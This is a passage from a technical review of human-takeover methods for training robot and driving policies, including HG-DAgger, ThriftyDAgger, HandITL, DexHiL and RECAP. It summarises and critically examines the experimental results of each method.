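Starts inside the estimated safe set led to about 12 times fewer collisions and 20 times fewer road departures than starts outside it. Both groups came from the same range of positions, angles and speeds, which was meant to exclude unrealistically dangerous starts. However, the stated range of sideways positions is twelve metres wide, and the two-lane road is only six. If the researchers used the full range, some cars began off the road, which may explain part of the difference.

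In a second, more direct test of the threshold, on 40 random obstacle layouts, τ was close to the best possible value for telling free road apart from obstacles and verges. Kelly and colleagues note that free road is only a stand-in for safety, since a car can be on clear road and already be unable to stop in time.

The threshold τ can also miss dangerous states. Because it is an average, some of the takeovers behind it, perhaps about half, must have happened at lower doubt. In those cases the driver saw danger in a state that the threshold classes as safe. Doubt also stays low if the ensemble agrees on a mistake. The researchers used τ only to assess the finished policy, though they suggest that a later system could use it to decide when to hand control to a more cautious controller.

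### The driving experiments

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road without hitting them or leaving the road. The cars stood 30 metres apart, give or take five, each in a randomly chosen lane.

All the methods started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labelled steps of human driving. Each then had five more rounds of training, with about 2,000 new labels per round. The last round of HG-DAgger produced fewer because the novice was by then avoiding unsafe states without help. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger in simulation on eight fixed obstacle layouts.

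The researchers then trained and tested policies on a real car, but the obstacles were still simulated. One person used a second steering wheel and set of pedals while viewing the simulated road, and a safety driver watched over the car itself. On five fixed layouts, the results were:

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
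| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The HG-DAgger policy's steering was also 21.1% closer to the human driver's than the DAgger policy's was, by a standard measure of how much two distributions overlap.

Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little vehicle data for strong statistical conclusions, and describe the results as a reason to test the method further. The reported rates imply that the cloning and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that crashed once per kilometre on average would have about a 37% chance of completing any one kilometre without a crash. The table therefore can't establish that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger, and most of the evidence for preferring it to DAgger comes from the simulations. The advantage over cloning is more convincing, because a difference of six departures against none is less likely to be due to chance.

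### What the recordings leave out

HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever a human expert cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it, as Kelly and colleagues note in a footnote. Liu and colleagues cite a delay of one to two seconds for an average user. The simulated test runs of HG-DAgger began at four to five metres per second. At five, the vehicle would travel five to ten metres during that delay, out of the 30 between obstacles. On a motorway, at 30 metres per second, it would travel 30 to 60.

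A late takeover also limits what the policy can learn. Recording starts when the person takes over, so the data include the escape from a near-collision but no better actions for the moments before it.

HG-DAgger learns nothing from stretches where the person doesn't take over. Its data therefore doesn't distinguish excellent driving from moments when the person was looking away, or from clumsy but safe driving that didn't seem worth interrupting. Plain DAgger would have required a label at every one of those steps, and the labels for the clumsy driving would have been useful.

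Because of this gap, DAgger's guarantee also does not carry over to HG-DAgger. The guarantee depends on the policy's loss over all the states that come up, each with an expert label. A policy trained by HG-DAgger could match every recorded action and still perform badly in states where the person did not intervene. A similar bound would require assuming that the actions the person let pass incurred no loss. Kelly and colleagues cite DAgger's guarantees but claim none for their own method.

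Part of the original argument still holds. DAgger reduces the expert's share of control on a schedule. HG-DAgger has no such schedule, but people take over less often as the policy improves, which has a similar effect. Fewer takeovers also mean that data comes in more slowly. If a policy fails once in a thousand runs, someone has to watch about a thousand runs to record one recovery.

The lost guarantee was of limited use for deep networks anyway, since they don't meet its conditions. Laskey and colleagues also prove that in some problems demonstrations lead to the best policy given enough data, while DAgger may settle on a worse one. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that DAgger's policies do nearly as well as the best single policy on the states collected. If those states are full of difficult recoveries, even the best policy may do poorly on them. HG-DAgger could have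 the same problem, because all the data it adds comes from recoveries. In the driving experiment, though, the original demonstrations still made up at least half of the data.

### From one car to robot arms

The case for HG-DAgger therefore rests on experiments, and the larger ones involve robot arms. Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) chose HG-DAgger in *BC-Z* because they considered plain DAgger notoriously hard to use for manipulation. Few people could specify the right position, orientation and gripper setting for a robot hand ten times a second while the policy moves the arm.

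The operators stood behind the robot with a virtual-reality controller in each hand. While the policy attempted a task, an operator could grip an override switch, correct the arm's motion, then release the switch. The team first collected 11,108 full demonstrations across 100 tasks, then added 14,769 episodes over 16 rounds of HG-DAgger, running the latest policy in each round.

They also compared two policies trained on the same number of episodes, one on demonstrations alone and the other on half demonstrations and half HG-DAgger episodes. The takeovers helped more than extra demonstrations did. The policy trained on the mix succeeded 53% of the time at placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl, compared with 27% for the other policy. Across a set of eight tasks, the rates were 47% and 23%.

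This seems to conflict with the simulations of Laskey and colleagues, in which an expressive policy gained nothing from DAgger. The most likely explanation is that enough demonstrations can cover most of a small grid, but not a table with up to 15 household objects in random positions.

Corrections were not enough to make a policy succeed when it had too little other data. Jang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four difficult tasks, using more than 300 demonstrations per task, including takeovers, and all four policies failed completely. Sharing data across tasks made a larger difference than takeovers. A policy trained on 1,000 episodes of the bottle task alone succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained on every task.

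The team could also track progress by counting takeovers, since policies that needed fewer interventions per episode had higher success rates. This saved robot time that separate tests would have used. However, the two measures are partly linked by definition, because an episode counted as a success only if the operator didn't intervene. The number of interventions also depends on how patient the operator is.

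#### Takeovers in current VLAs

Most developers still adapt a vision-language-action model to a new robot without takeovers. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how these models are built and used, the default is supervised fine-tuning on the target robot. HG-DAgger is one of the methods teams add afterwards.

*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, trained one policy on ten two-armed robots at once. Some restocked grocery shelves while others folded laundry or assembled boxes. People stepped in when a robot failed or seemed likely to. The robots sent their recordings to a central server, which trained the policy continuously and returned updated parameters, typically within seconds to tens of seconds. Each robot switched to the new version between episodes. After three hours, success rates on the three kinds of task were 94%, 96% and 98%.

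In another test, the researchers started with a policy trained on half of their original data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of running the policy with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those three hours are clock time. If four robots ran at once, the most used in the smaller tests, that would be twelve hours of robot time, still far less than 80.

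More robots also made training faster. Reaching 80% success took 173.6 minutes with one robot and 71.7 minutes with four. Policies with more initial training data started and finished with higher success rates, so corrections didn't make up for a weak start.

Unlike plain HG-DAgger, the *SOP* version sends the robot's unassisted runs for training as well as the takeovers. This fills the gaps in the record, but a policy that imitates its own runs may also reinforce habits that nobody corrected. The experiments don't separate the effect of this extra data from that of the corrections.

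*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) stays much closer to the original. Operators take over when the robot stalls, makes a mistake or becomes unsafe, and only the parts under human control become training data. After each round, the team trains a new policy from the same starting point on all the demonstrations and corrections so far. Unlike in the original, the team discards corrections from episodes that ended in failure.

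Action chunks add another restriction, because each training example must contain 50 consecutive actions from a single stretch of human control. If the actions are recorded at the same rate as the robot's controller runs, 30 commands a second, the software discards any correction shorter than about 1.7 seconds, however skilful it was.

The team tested this on three real tasks, with both their own model and an existing one, π0.5. Neither model could fold a garment within the two-minute limit after training on demonstrations alone, and corrections substantially improved both. As corrections accumulated, performance on folding and on placing lettered blocks rose quickly and then levelled off, while performance on plugging in an Ethernet cable kept improving. The corrections were added to a fixed set of demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from having more data. The equal-sized comparison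 by Jang and colleagues is better evidence that corrections themselves are worth more.

*π∗0.6* (2025) combines human takeovers, which it calls DAgger-style coaching, with reinforcement learning. This lets the policy also learn from the outcomes of the robot's own attempts, but people still have to intervene, judge the results and reset the scene between attempts. *Meituan-Robotics-0* still uses plain HG-DAgger, both as a complete training method and as a baseline for newer ones. On the Ethernet task, HG-DAgger did worse than a method that used the same corrections but also trained on the robot actions they replaced.

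## Who starts a takeover and how control changes hands

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the robot for the whole run, which is manageable with one robot, hard with three and impractical with fifty. In a robot-gated takeover, software on the robot triggers requests for help, so the person can do other work between requests.

Whoever starts the takeover, control passes to a person in the middle of a task. A robot hand gripping a drill may drop it at that moment, and the fumble can end up in the training data.

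### When the robot asks for help

SafeDAgger, an early robot-gated method, estimates how far the robot's next action is from the one a person would choose and triggers a request for help when the difference is large. EnsembleDAgger triggers a request when uncertainty, measured by disagreement within an ensemble of models, is too high.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that both signals can mislead. A large difference between the robot's action and the person's hardly matters while a gripper crosses empty space, but a small difference can ruin a grasp. Disagreement between networks shows that a state is unfamiliar, yet robots also fail in familiar states that require precision, such as the last few centimetres before a spoon reaches someone's mouth.

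A system must also determine when the robot should take back control. Suppose a robot asks for help when its estimated difference rises above 0.5 and resumes when it falls below 0.5. If the estimate hovers around that value, control flips back and forth every few steps. LazyDAgger extends SafeDAgger with separate thresholds, so the robot might ask for help at 0.5 but resume only below 0.2. This makes takeovers longer and less frequent.

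Fewer switches matter because each one costs the person time. Hoque and colleagues write the burden of a run as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, I is the number of actions the person performs in each, and L is the delay from switching control there and back, measured in time steps. If L is 20, ten takeovers of 5 steps each cost 10 × (20 + 5) = 250 steps, while one takeover of 50 steps costs 70.

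#### ThriftyDAgger's rule

ThriftyDAgger asks for help when a state is either novel or risky. Novelty is the variance of an ensemble's outputs, averaged over the components of the action. Risk is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal from state s after action a, discounted by how long it will take. A network learns Q from the steps that the robot and the person have recorded. Its training target is 1 in a goal state. Everywhere else it is γ times the estimate for the next state, with γ slightly below 1.

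Because of the discount, the risk score reflects distance from the goal as well as danger. If γ is 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 10 steps has a risk of about 0.10, while one that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of about 0.63.

The complete rule is:

- The robot asks for help if Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s) > β_h.
- It takes control back if ‖a_robot − a_human‖² < δ_r and Risk(s) < β_r.

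During a takeover, the policy keeps computing the action it would have taken, so the software can compare it with the human's action. The risk threshold for returning control to the policy, β_r, is lower than the threshold for asking for human help, as in LazyDAgger.

The software sets all four thresholds, and the person chooses only α, the share of time steps at which the robot should ask. The software sets δ_h and β_h so that a fraction α of the states visited so far would exceed each one. With α at 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, 100 states lie above δ_h and 100 lie above β_h. For resuming, δ_r is the average difference between the robot's and the person's actions on the states the person has visited, and β_r is the median risk.

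This makes the thresholds relative. A nearly perfect robot will still request help in its worst 1% of states, and a very poor one won't request it in many more. The budget limits only how often the robot requests help, so the person may still have to control it for a long time after each request.

#### How well it worked

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, with a person helping by keyboard. Every method began with the same 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then ran for 10,000 steps, in attempts of up to 175 steps each. The counts of takeovers and human actions come from successful training runs.

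| Method | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Success alone | Success with a person on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, and removing either novelty or risk from its rule cut success to 49 out of 100. But it also collected about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead.

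Setting α to 0.01 also did not keep the person's share of the time small. Novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, for a total of nearly twice α. After those requests, the person was in control for about 42% of all steps.

Whether this saves human time depends on L. With the table's numbers in the formula for B, ThriftyDAgger requires less human time than SafeDAgger when a switch takes more than about 8 steps. The threshold is about 38 steps against HG-DAgger and 52 against LazyDAgger. However, the comparison with HG-DAgger leaves out the time people spend watching the robot, and reducing that time is the main reason for letting the robot ask for help.

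A study with ten people measured that time more directly. Each person supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task and played a memory card game only when no robot was signaling for help. With HG-DAgger they didn't play the game, because they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in.

In 350 time steps, the three robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. People also found 33.0 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 20.9 with LazyDAgger and 17.7 with SafeDAgger. They reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people struggled with HG-DAgger because they had to watch three robots at once, and with SafeDAgger because it constantly interrupted them.

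With HG-DAgger, people decided when to take over and had nothing else to do, but they got less work out of three robots than people who played cards while waiting for takeover requests. People did fine with HG-DAgger on the single-robot task.

The last experiment used a real surgical robot, which had to route a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight using only small camera images. Behavioural cloning never succeeded. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference too small to show which is better. Both succeeded in every run when a person was on call.

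### A robot that is wrong and confident

In robot-gated takeover, a robot that doesn't detect its own mistake won't ask for help. In the ring experiment, LazyDAgger's robot failed in 9 of 20 runs even with a capable person on call. In each of those runs, it either did not ask for help when it needed to or took control back too soon. ThriftyDAgger without its novelty signal failed in 8 of 20.

The complete ThriftyDAgger had no such failures in 20 runs, but a robot that fails this way in 14% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without one.

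Each signal can miss mistakes. Novelty, like HG-DAgger's doubt, stays low when the networks all make the same mistake. The risk estimate is reliable only near states the network has trained on, so Hoque and colleagues let novelty trigger a request regardless of risk. If novelty misses an unfamiliar state, no other part of the rule is designed to catch it.

Neither signal measures what the person wants beyond reaching the goal. The risk estimate depends on which states count as success, which for the coffee cup might be any state with the cup standing on the table. A robot that carries the cup far too high nearly always reaches such a state, so its risk is low. Its novelty is also low if the cup was carried that high in every demonstration. The person sitting beside the arm would want to correct it, but neither signal would prompt the robot to ask for help, so the person has to start this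 kind of correction.

#### Monitors that check the work

A separate monitor can avoid relying on the policy's own confidence. In *Genie Centurion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) built one called Task Sentinel for robots made by AgiBot. It is a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters and an added output that classifies the current step as complete or not. When the step is classified as complete, the robot moves on to the next one. If that doesn't happen within a time limit, the robot stops and waits for a person.

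Wang and colleagues trained a monitor to detect completed steps rather than detect failures directly. A finished step looks much the same throughout training, but the policy's mistakes change, so a failure detector would soon be out of date. Annotators marked the start and end of every step. The last second of each successful step counted as complete and everything else as incomplete.

This approach can catch a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing, because the ham still isn't on the sandwich when time runs out. But if a robot knocks over a glass two seconds into a step with a 20-second limit, the call for help may not come until 18 seconds later. The monitor can also report with confidence that a step is done when it isn't, and the robot then moves on to the next one. The monitor also misses the carried cup, because that step ends with the cup on the table.

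On tasks that involve contact, a monitor can respond faster by comparing the force the robot expects with the force a sensor measures. It then calls a human as soon as a plug jams, but not when a plug goes smoothly into the wrong socket.

### How many robots one person can help

If each robot needs a person for a fraction f of the time, one person can help at most 1/f robots, and fewer in practice because some will need help at the same time. In the study with the card game, people using ThriftyDAgger performed 179.4 actions in 350 steps, or about 60 per robot. At that rate, f is about 0.17 and the limit is just under six robots, which would leave the person no time for the card game.

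Wang and colleagues measured this on real robots. One person looked after two of them making sandwiches, with Task Sentinel calling for help. They repeated the test with policies of different quality:

| Success rate of the policy | Share of frames that needed a person | Collection efficiency (maximum 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 1.86 |
| 60% | 39% | 1.90 |
| 80% | 27% | 1.92 |

Collection efficiency measures how many robots' worth of usable data one person produces. It subtracts only the time robots spend waiting for a response, so it looks high even when the person is almost always busy. With the weakest policy, each robot needed help 47% of the time, so two robots would occupy a person 94% of the time. With the best policy, each robot needed help 27% of the time, so one person could look after three robots and perhaps part of a fourth. One person could look after 20 robots only if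 each needed help less than 5% of the time.

When several robots request help at once, the system needs a way to decide which one gets it first. ThriftyDAgger's rule applies to only one robot at a time, and in the study the robots waited in a queue. Fleet-DAgger, a 2022 method from the same Berkeley laboratory, extended robot-gated takeover to fleets. Wang and colleagues credit it and a later system, Sirius-Fleet, with scheduling and predicting the need for supervision, but note that neither had been tested on long or precise two-armed tasks.

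Having robots queue for human help is acceptable only if they are safe while they wait. A simulated arm can hold a ring indefinitely, and a real arm can usually pause above a sandwich. A robot that has lost its balance, or a car in moving traffic, may not be able to wait.

### The jump when a person takes over

Once someone decides on a takeover, control has to pass from the policy to the operator's device. This is easy with a joystick, which is centred and commands no motion until someone moves it. It is much harder with a glove that copies the operator's fingers.

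If an operator takes over with an open hand while the robot's hand is gripping a drill, ordinary teleoperation commands the robot to match the open hand, and the drill falls. *Hand-in-the-Loop* calls this a gesture jump. The paper's robot has two arms and two hands with 56 joints in total, so an operator is unlikely to be able to match its pose before taking over.

The solution, HandITL, is to copy changes in the operator's hand instead of its pose. In simplified form, the target for each fingertip is

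v_robot(t) = v_robot(t₀) + [v_human(t) − v_human(t₀)]

where v is the vector from wrist to fingertip and t₀ is the moment of takeover. At t₀ the bracket is zero, so the robot hand stays exactly where it is. If the operator then bends a finger by one centimetre, the robot's finger bends by about a centimetre from its own starting point.

If the software only copied changes in the operator's hand pose, the operator's thumb and finger could meet while the robot's were still a centimetre apart. So when the operator's fingertips come close together, the software also pulls the robot's into a pinch. At every control step, it solves for the best hand pose, with penalties for collisions between fingers and sudden joint movements.

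For the arms, the software instead measures how fast the operator's wrists moved over the last 0.04 seconds, smooths the result and adds it to the policy's motion. When the operator holds still, the addition fades to zero. This allows both a full takeover, in which the operator's commands dominate, and a "copilot" mode, in which the policy keeps working while the operator makes small adjustments.

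In one test, operators took over while the robot was holding a bread clip. Switching directly to teleoperation made the joint commands jump by 0.0438 on average, and HandITL reduced the jump by 99.8%, to 0.000068. With a drill, the reduction was about 99%. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, while HandITL kept a stable grasp in nearly every attempt.

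The researchers also tested how well operators worked after taking over. In ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, operators had to repeat a grasp 8 times with ordinary teleoperation and once with HandITL, and the average time fell from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. With a drill, HandITL was slightly faster, but operators succeeded in pressing the trigger in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 for ordinary teleoperation. With HandITL, the robot's fingers don't mirror the operator's exactly, so operators sometimes had to adapt before they could find the trigger, with no sense of touch to help them.

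The team compared an hour of corrections with an hour of new demonstrations, each added to 20 hours of existing data. Across three long tasks, policies trained with the corrections scored 19% better on average. Copilot corrections generally worked better than full takeovers, probably because they kept the robot closer to what the policy would have done. Each policy had only ten test runs per task, so the evidence for a difference between the two modes is tentative.

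### Pressing on a policy that keeps running

A takeover can also cause a jump in force. If a robot is pressing a heavy book against a shelf when its policy stops, that force disappears unless the person immediately supplies it.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* avoids this by leaving the policy running while the person presses on the handle. The controller gives way like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons moves the arm about one centimetre. Moving it ten centimetres would take 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms. This makes large corrections difficult, which is useful because they would take the robot into states the policy has never seen. The person can also feel through the handle which way the policy is moving the arm.

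A button on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends. A small network, trained on just 50 corrected runs, adds to the base policy's motion. It outputs small changes in the hand's position and angle, along with a target contact force. The base policy produces a new chunk of motion once a second, but the added network runs 50 times a second, so it can respond to contact in the middle of a chunk.

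Much of the work went into choosing what the added network trains on:

- Steps without a correction stay in the data, labelled as zero change, so that the network learns when to leave the base policy alone.
- Steps just after a correction begins appear four times as often, because they show both what went wrong and how to fix it.
- Steps just before a correction do not get this extra weight, and success fell when they did. The policy was often already going wrong at that point, but the label still said zero.

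The robot had to stand books up on a shelf and fit a belt around two pulleys. Each policy had 20 test runs per task:

| Policy | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 20% |
| Added network, trained on takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| Added network, trained on presses | 100% | 70% |

The gains of 60 and 50 are percentage points, so success more than doubled on the books and more than tripled on the belt. Takeovers scored lower with the same handle and the same kind of network, so the comparison is a fair test of how people corrected the robot. Networks trained on takeovers sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the belt hard above the pulley. The complete method also beat the best version without force by 45 points on the books and 20 on the belt.

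The 70% for the belt is the better of two results. The researchers tried the added network with and without the base policy's action as an input, and reported whichever version did better on each task. The other version reached only 25% on the belt but did better on the books, so someone with a new task would not know in advance which to use.

A single round of correction and training worked best, unlike in DAgger. When the researchers updated the added network in several small batches, people had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every time. The method also needs a reasonable starting policy, and the researchers recommend one that already succeeds 10% to 20% of the time.

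### Taking over an arm and a hand together

*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses lighter equipment than HandITL to control one arm with one many-fingered hand. The operator wears a glove and holds a small cube with printed markers, which a single camera tracks. At takeover, the software stores the positions of the cube and the robot's wrist, then applies the cube's later movement to the wrist, so the arm starts from its current position.

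The fingers have no such starting point because a network translates the glove's readings directly into finger joint positions, so the operator's hand presumably has to be in roughly the right pose at takeover. The network learns the four fingers first and then the thumb, because a network trained on all five at once tended to turn every grasp into a pinch.

If a run includes several takeovers, DexHiL trains only on the part from the last takeover to the end of the task. These segments are short, so training gives them extra weight to bring them up to half of the total weight. If corrections made up 10% of the data, each correction step would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and every other step about 0.56.

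Han and colleagues compared three policies after three rounds, all trained on the same number of recordings:

| Training data | Pulling out a tissue | Lifting a soft toy |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 15/20 | 7/20 |
| With corrections, unweighted | 16/20 | 4/20 |
| With corrections, weighted | 19/20 | 13/20 |

Without the extra weight, corrections made almost no difference on the tissue and may have made things worse on the toy. A better way of taking over therefore does little if a few seconds of good correction get no extra weight among hours of ordinary data.

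The paper also reports that DexHiL needed 13 minutes of human work, compared with 20 for demonstrations alone. Each demonstration took 10 seconds and each correction took 3, so 60 of each add up to exactly 13 minutes. The figure therefore seems to leave out the time the person spent watching for mistakes, which could easily be most of the work in a human-gated method.

### Rewinding before the correction

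With all of these devices, the operator takes over from wherever the robot is when they react, which may be too late to show how to avoid the mistake. In *Genie Centurion*, the operator can hold down a button to move the robot back to a state recorded in the last three seconds, then take over from there.

If a person reacts 1.5 seconds after a bad grasp begins, rewinding three seconds returns the robot to 1.5 seconds before the grasp began, and the person can then record a correct one. However, the robot stores only its own state, so rewinding can lift its arm away from a misplaced slice of ham but can't repair a broken egg.

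Wang and colleagues compared rewinding with direct takeover on the sandwich task. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit:

| Starting policy | Direct takeover | Rewind |
|---|---|---|
| 20% success | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% success | 0.84 | 0.91 |

A weak policy makes many mistakes, so it needs examples of recovery, which rewinding removes from the data, while a strong policy mostly needs cleaner first attempts. This fits the reasoning behind DAgger, but the evidence comes from one task with ten trials per score, and the gap for the stronger policy is small.

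With 60 recordings per task, the complete system, which used both kinds of correction, scored an average of 0.84 over four tasks. The score was 0.26 with ordinary demonstrations and 0.48 with demonstrations in which a person deliberately disturbed the scene.

### Attention, delay and data

Pressing a handle produced the cleanest data in these comparisons, but it requires one person per robot, close enough to touch it. HandITL and DexHiL also had an operator watching for the right moment to take over. That operator knows what the robot has just been doing and can start correcting almost at once. If the robot signals for help instead, the person can attend to other things but takes over without that knowledge.

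When a robot requests a takeover, the delay includes the time the software takes to detect the problem, the time the person takes to notice the call and turn to the robot, and the time they need to work out what went wrong. A relative mapping like HandITL's removes the need to match the robot's pose, but it doesn't shorten these other steps. Three seconds of rewind are enough to cover the reaction time of someone who is already watching, but probably not enough for someone who was busy with something else, such as playing cards.

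Data quality depends on who decides when to take over, as well as on the device. Human-gated recordings contain no corrections for mistakes the person missed, and robot-gated recordings contain none for mistakes the software failed to detect. The next policy trains without those corrections, so the mistakes persist in the following round.

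## Learning more from a takeover than the actions shown

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a mug and starts to close its gripper two centimetres too far to the left. A second later the operator takes over, hesitates, pulls the arm back, approaches again and lifts the mug. From this episode, HG-DAgger trains only on the operator's actions. These include the hesitation, which the policy should not learn, and leave out the second before the takeover, which is the clearest record of the mistake.

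Later methods try to use the part of the recording that HG-DAgger throws away, and to be more selective about the part it copies.

### Weighting the recording

The simplest change is to give takeover steps more weight in training. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues kept the robot's unassisted steps in the training data but sampled the takeover steps as often as all the others combined. People tend to take over at difficult moments, such as the last centimetre of an insertion, and these moments would otherwise make up a tiny share of the data. The extra weight in DexHiL is a recent version of this idea.

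Sirius, a system from 2023, also uses the moments before the takeover. It treats a takeover as a sign that the person disapproved of what the robot had just done. The training goal becomes

maximise Σ w_t log π(a_t | o_t)

where w_t is the weight of step t. Takeover steps get a high weight, ordinary robot steps a lower one, and steps just before a takeover a weight of zero. In the mug example, the misplaced grasp drops out of the data and the rescue counts more. However, a weight of zero only stops the policy from copying the bad grasp. The policy learns nothing that would steer it away from one.

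Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues had already proposed a way to learn from both the takeover and its absence, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They assume that a person lets the robot continue as long as its behaviour is good enough. If Q(s, a) is the long-run cost of action a in state s, and B is the most that the person will tolerate, a recording gives three kinds of constraint:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for each robot action that the person let pass.
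- Q(s, a) > B for the robot action that prompted the takeover.
- Q(s, a_H) ≤ Q(s, a′) during the takeover, where a_H is the person's action and a′ is any alternative.

Training adjusts Q to violate as few of these constraints as possible, and the policy then picks actions with a low cost. The constraint on actions that the person let pass fills a gap in HG-DAgger's data, which leaves out the robot's competent driving. It treats that driving only as acceptable, because one can infer little more from a person doing nothing.

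The implied approval is only as reliable as the supervision, because a person who is looking away also does nothing. Reaction time makes it less reliable too. If the person needs a second to respond, the action just before the takeover may be harmless, and the real mistake may have happened a second earlier, among the actions treated as approved.

### Takeovers inside reinforcement learning

All these methods treat the person's actions as correct. Reinforcement learning does not make that assumption, since it trains a policy to collect reward, and the value of a takeover therefore depends on its outcome.

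HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses data from human takeovers for reinforcement learning. According to *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it saves every step in one store of experience and also saves the steps under human control in a second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store, so corrections make up a large share of each batch even when they are rare.

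A network called a critic then learns to predict how much reward will follow an action. In the form that Zhao and colleagues use for action chunks, its training target is

y = R + γ^K Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward collected during a chunk of K actions, γ is slightly below 1, s′ is the state after the chunk, and a′ is what the current policy would do there. If an operator pulls the arm back and gains nothing by it, the critic should give that movement a low score even though a human made it.

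Takeovers also help the learner find reward. Many tasks give a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. A robot that has never plugged in a charger has received only zeros, so it can't tell from the reward which attempts came closer. One takeover that ends with the charger in its socket gives the critic a reward it can use to estimate the value of the steps that led there.

HIL-SERL trains a separate network for each task and doesn't build on a pretrained VLA. The methods below use outcomes and takeovers to further train a large policy that can already do part of the task.

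### RECAP and the advantage label

RECAP is the training method behind the π∗0.6 policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a cycle that they can repeat several times:

1. The policy attempts the task, typically hundreds of times. During some attempts an expert watches and takes over when necessary. People then label every attempt a success or a failure.
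2. A second network, the value function, trains on all the attempts and demonstrations for that task. From the camera images and the written command, it estimates how many steps remain until success.
3. Software uses these estimates to calculate an advantage for each action, and marks the action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise.
4. The VLA trains to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad. Its input includes the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".
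5. When the robot goes to work, the software always supplies the positive label.

The value function learns from a simple reward: 0 for the last step of a success, a large negative number for the last step of a failure, and −1 for every other step. For a successful attempt, the value of a moment is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second for these robots:

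A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

Suppose the value is −400 now and −330 a second later. Then A = −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps further along than expected. If the value had only risen to −390, A would be −40, and the action would probably get the negative label. (The real system rescales all values to lie between −1 and 0.)

The researchers generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in a round of attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they lowered that share to about 10%.

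The label lets the policy learn from bad attempts without repeating them. RECAP keeps a slow fold as an example of what the negative label means, while a filter would delete it. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other methods on the same data, one that weighted each action by its advantage and one that used a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP, although the weighted version reached a reasonable success rate.

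#### How RECAP labels human corrections

For human corrections, the software skips the calculation and always assigns the positive label. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. But they warn that a takeover disrupts the run, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They rely on takeovers to fix large mistakes and demonstrate solutions the policy would not find alone, and they refine the details using the robot's own attempts.

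RECAP keeps the calculated labels for the robot's part of an interrupted run. If the value drops as the gripper closes beside the mug, that movement gets the negative label, so RECAP can learn from moments that HG-DAgger ignores. The operator's hesitation a second later gets the positive label.

#### What the results show about corrections

Amin and colleagues measured throughput as the number of successful completions per hour. Compared with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled throughput on the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

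None of the experiments runs RECAP with and without corrections on the same task, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from people. The amount of human help varied from task to task:

| Task | Unassisted attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | None |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Box assembly | 600 per round | 360 per round |

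The T-shirt task shows that outcome labels can be enough. Success passed 90% after one round without corrections, and throughput was 50% higher after two. Corrections had become hard to give on this task because the policy was approaching the expert's speed. In the harder tasks, corrections and unassisted attempts were collected together, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

Another experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it is unclear whether takeovers contributed to the result. The robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text credits this entirely to reinforcement learning without takeovers, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 episodes with corrections for the same experiment.

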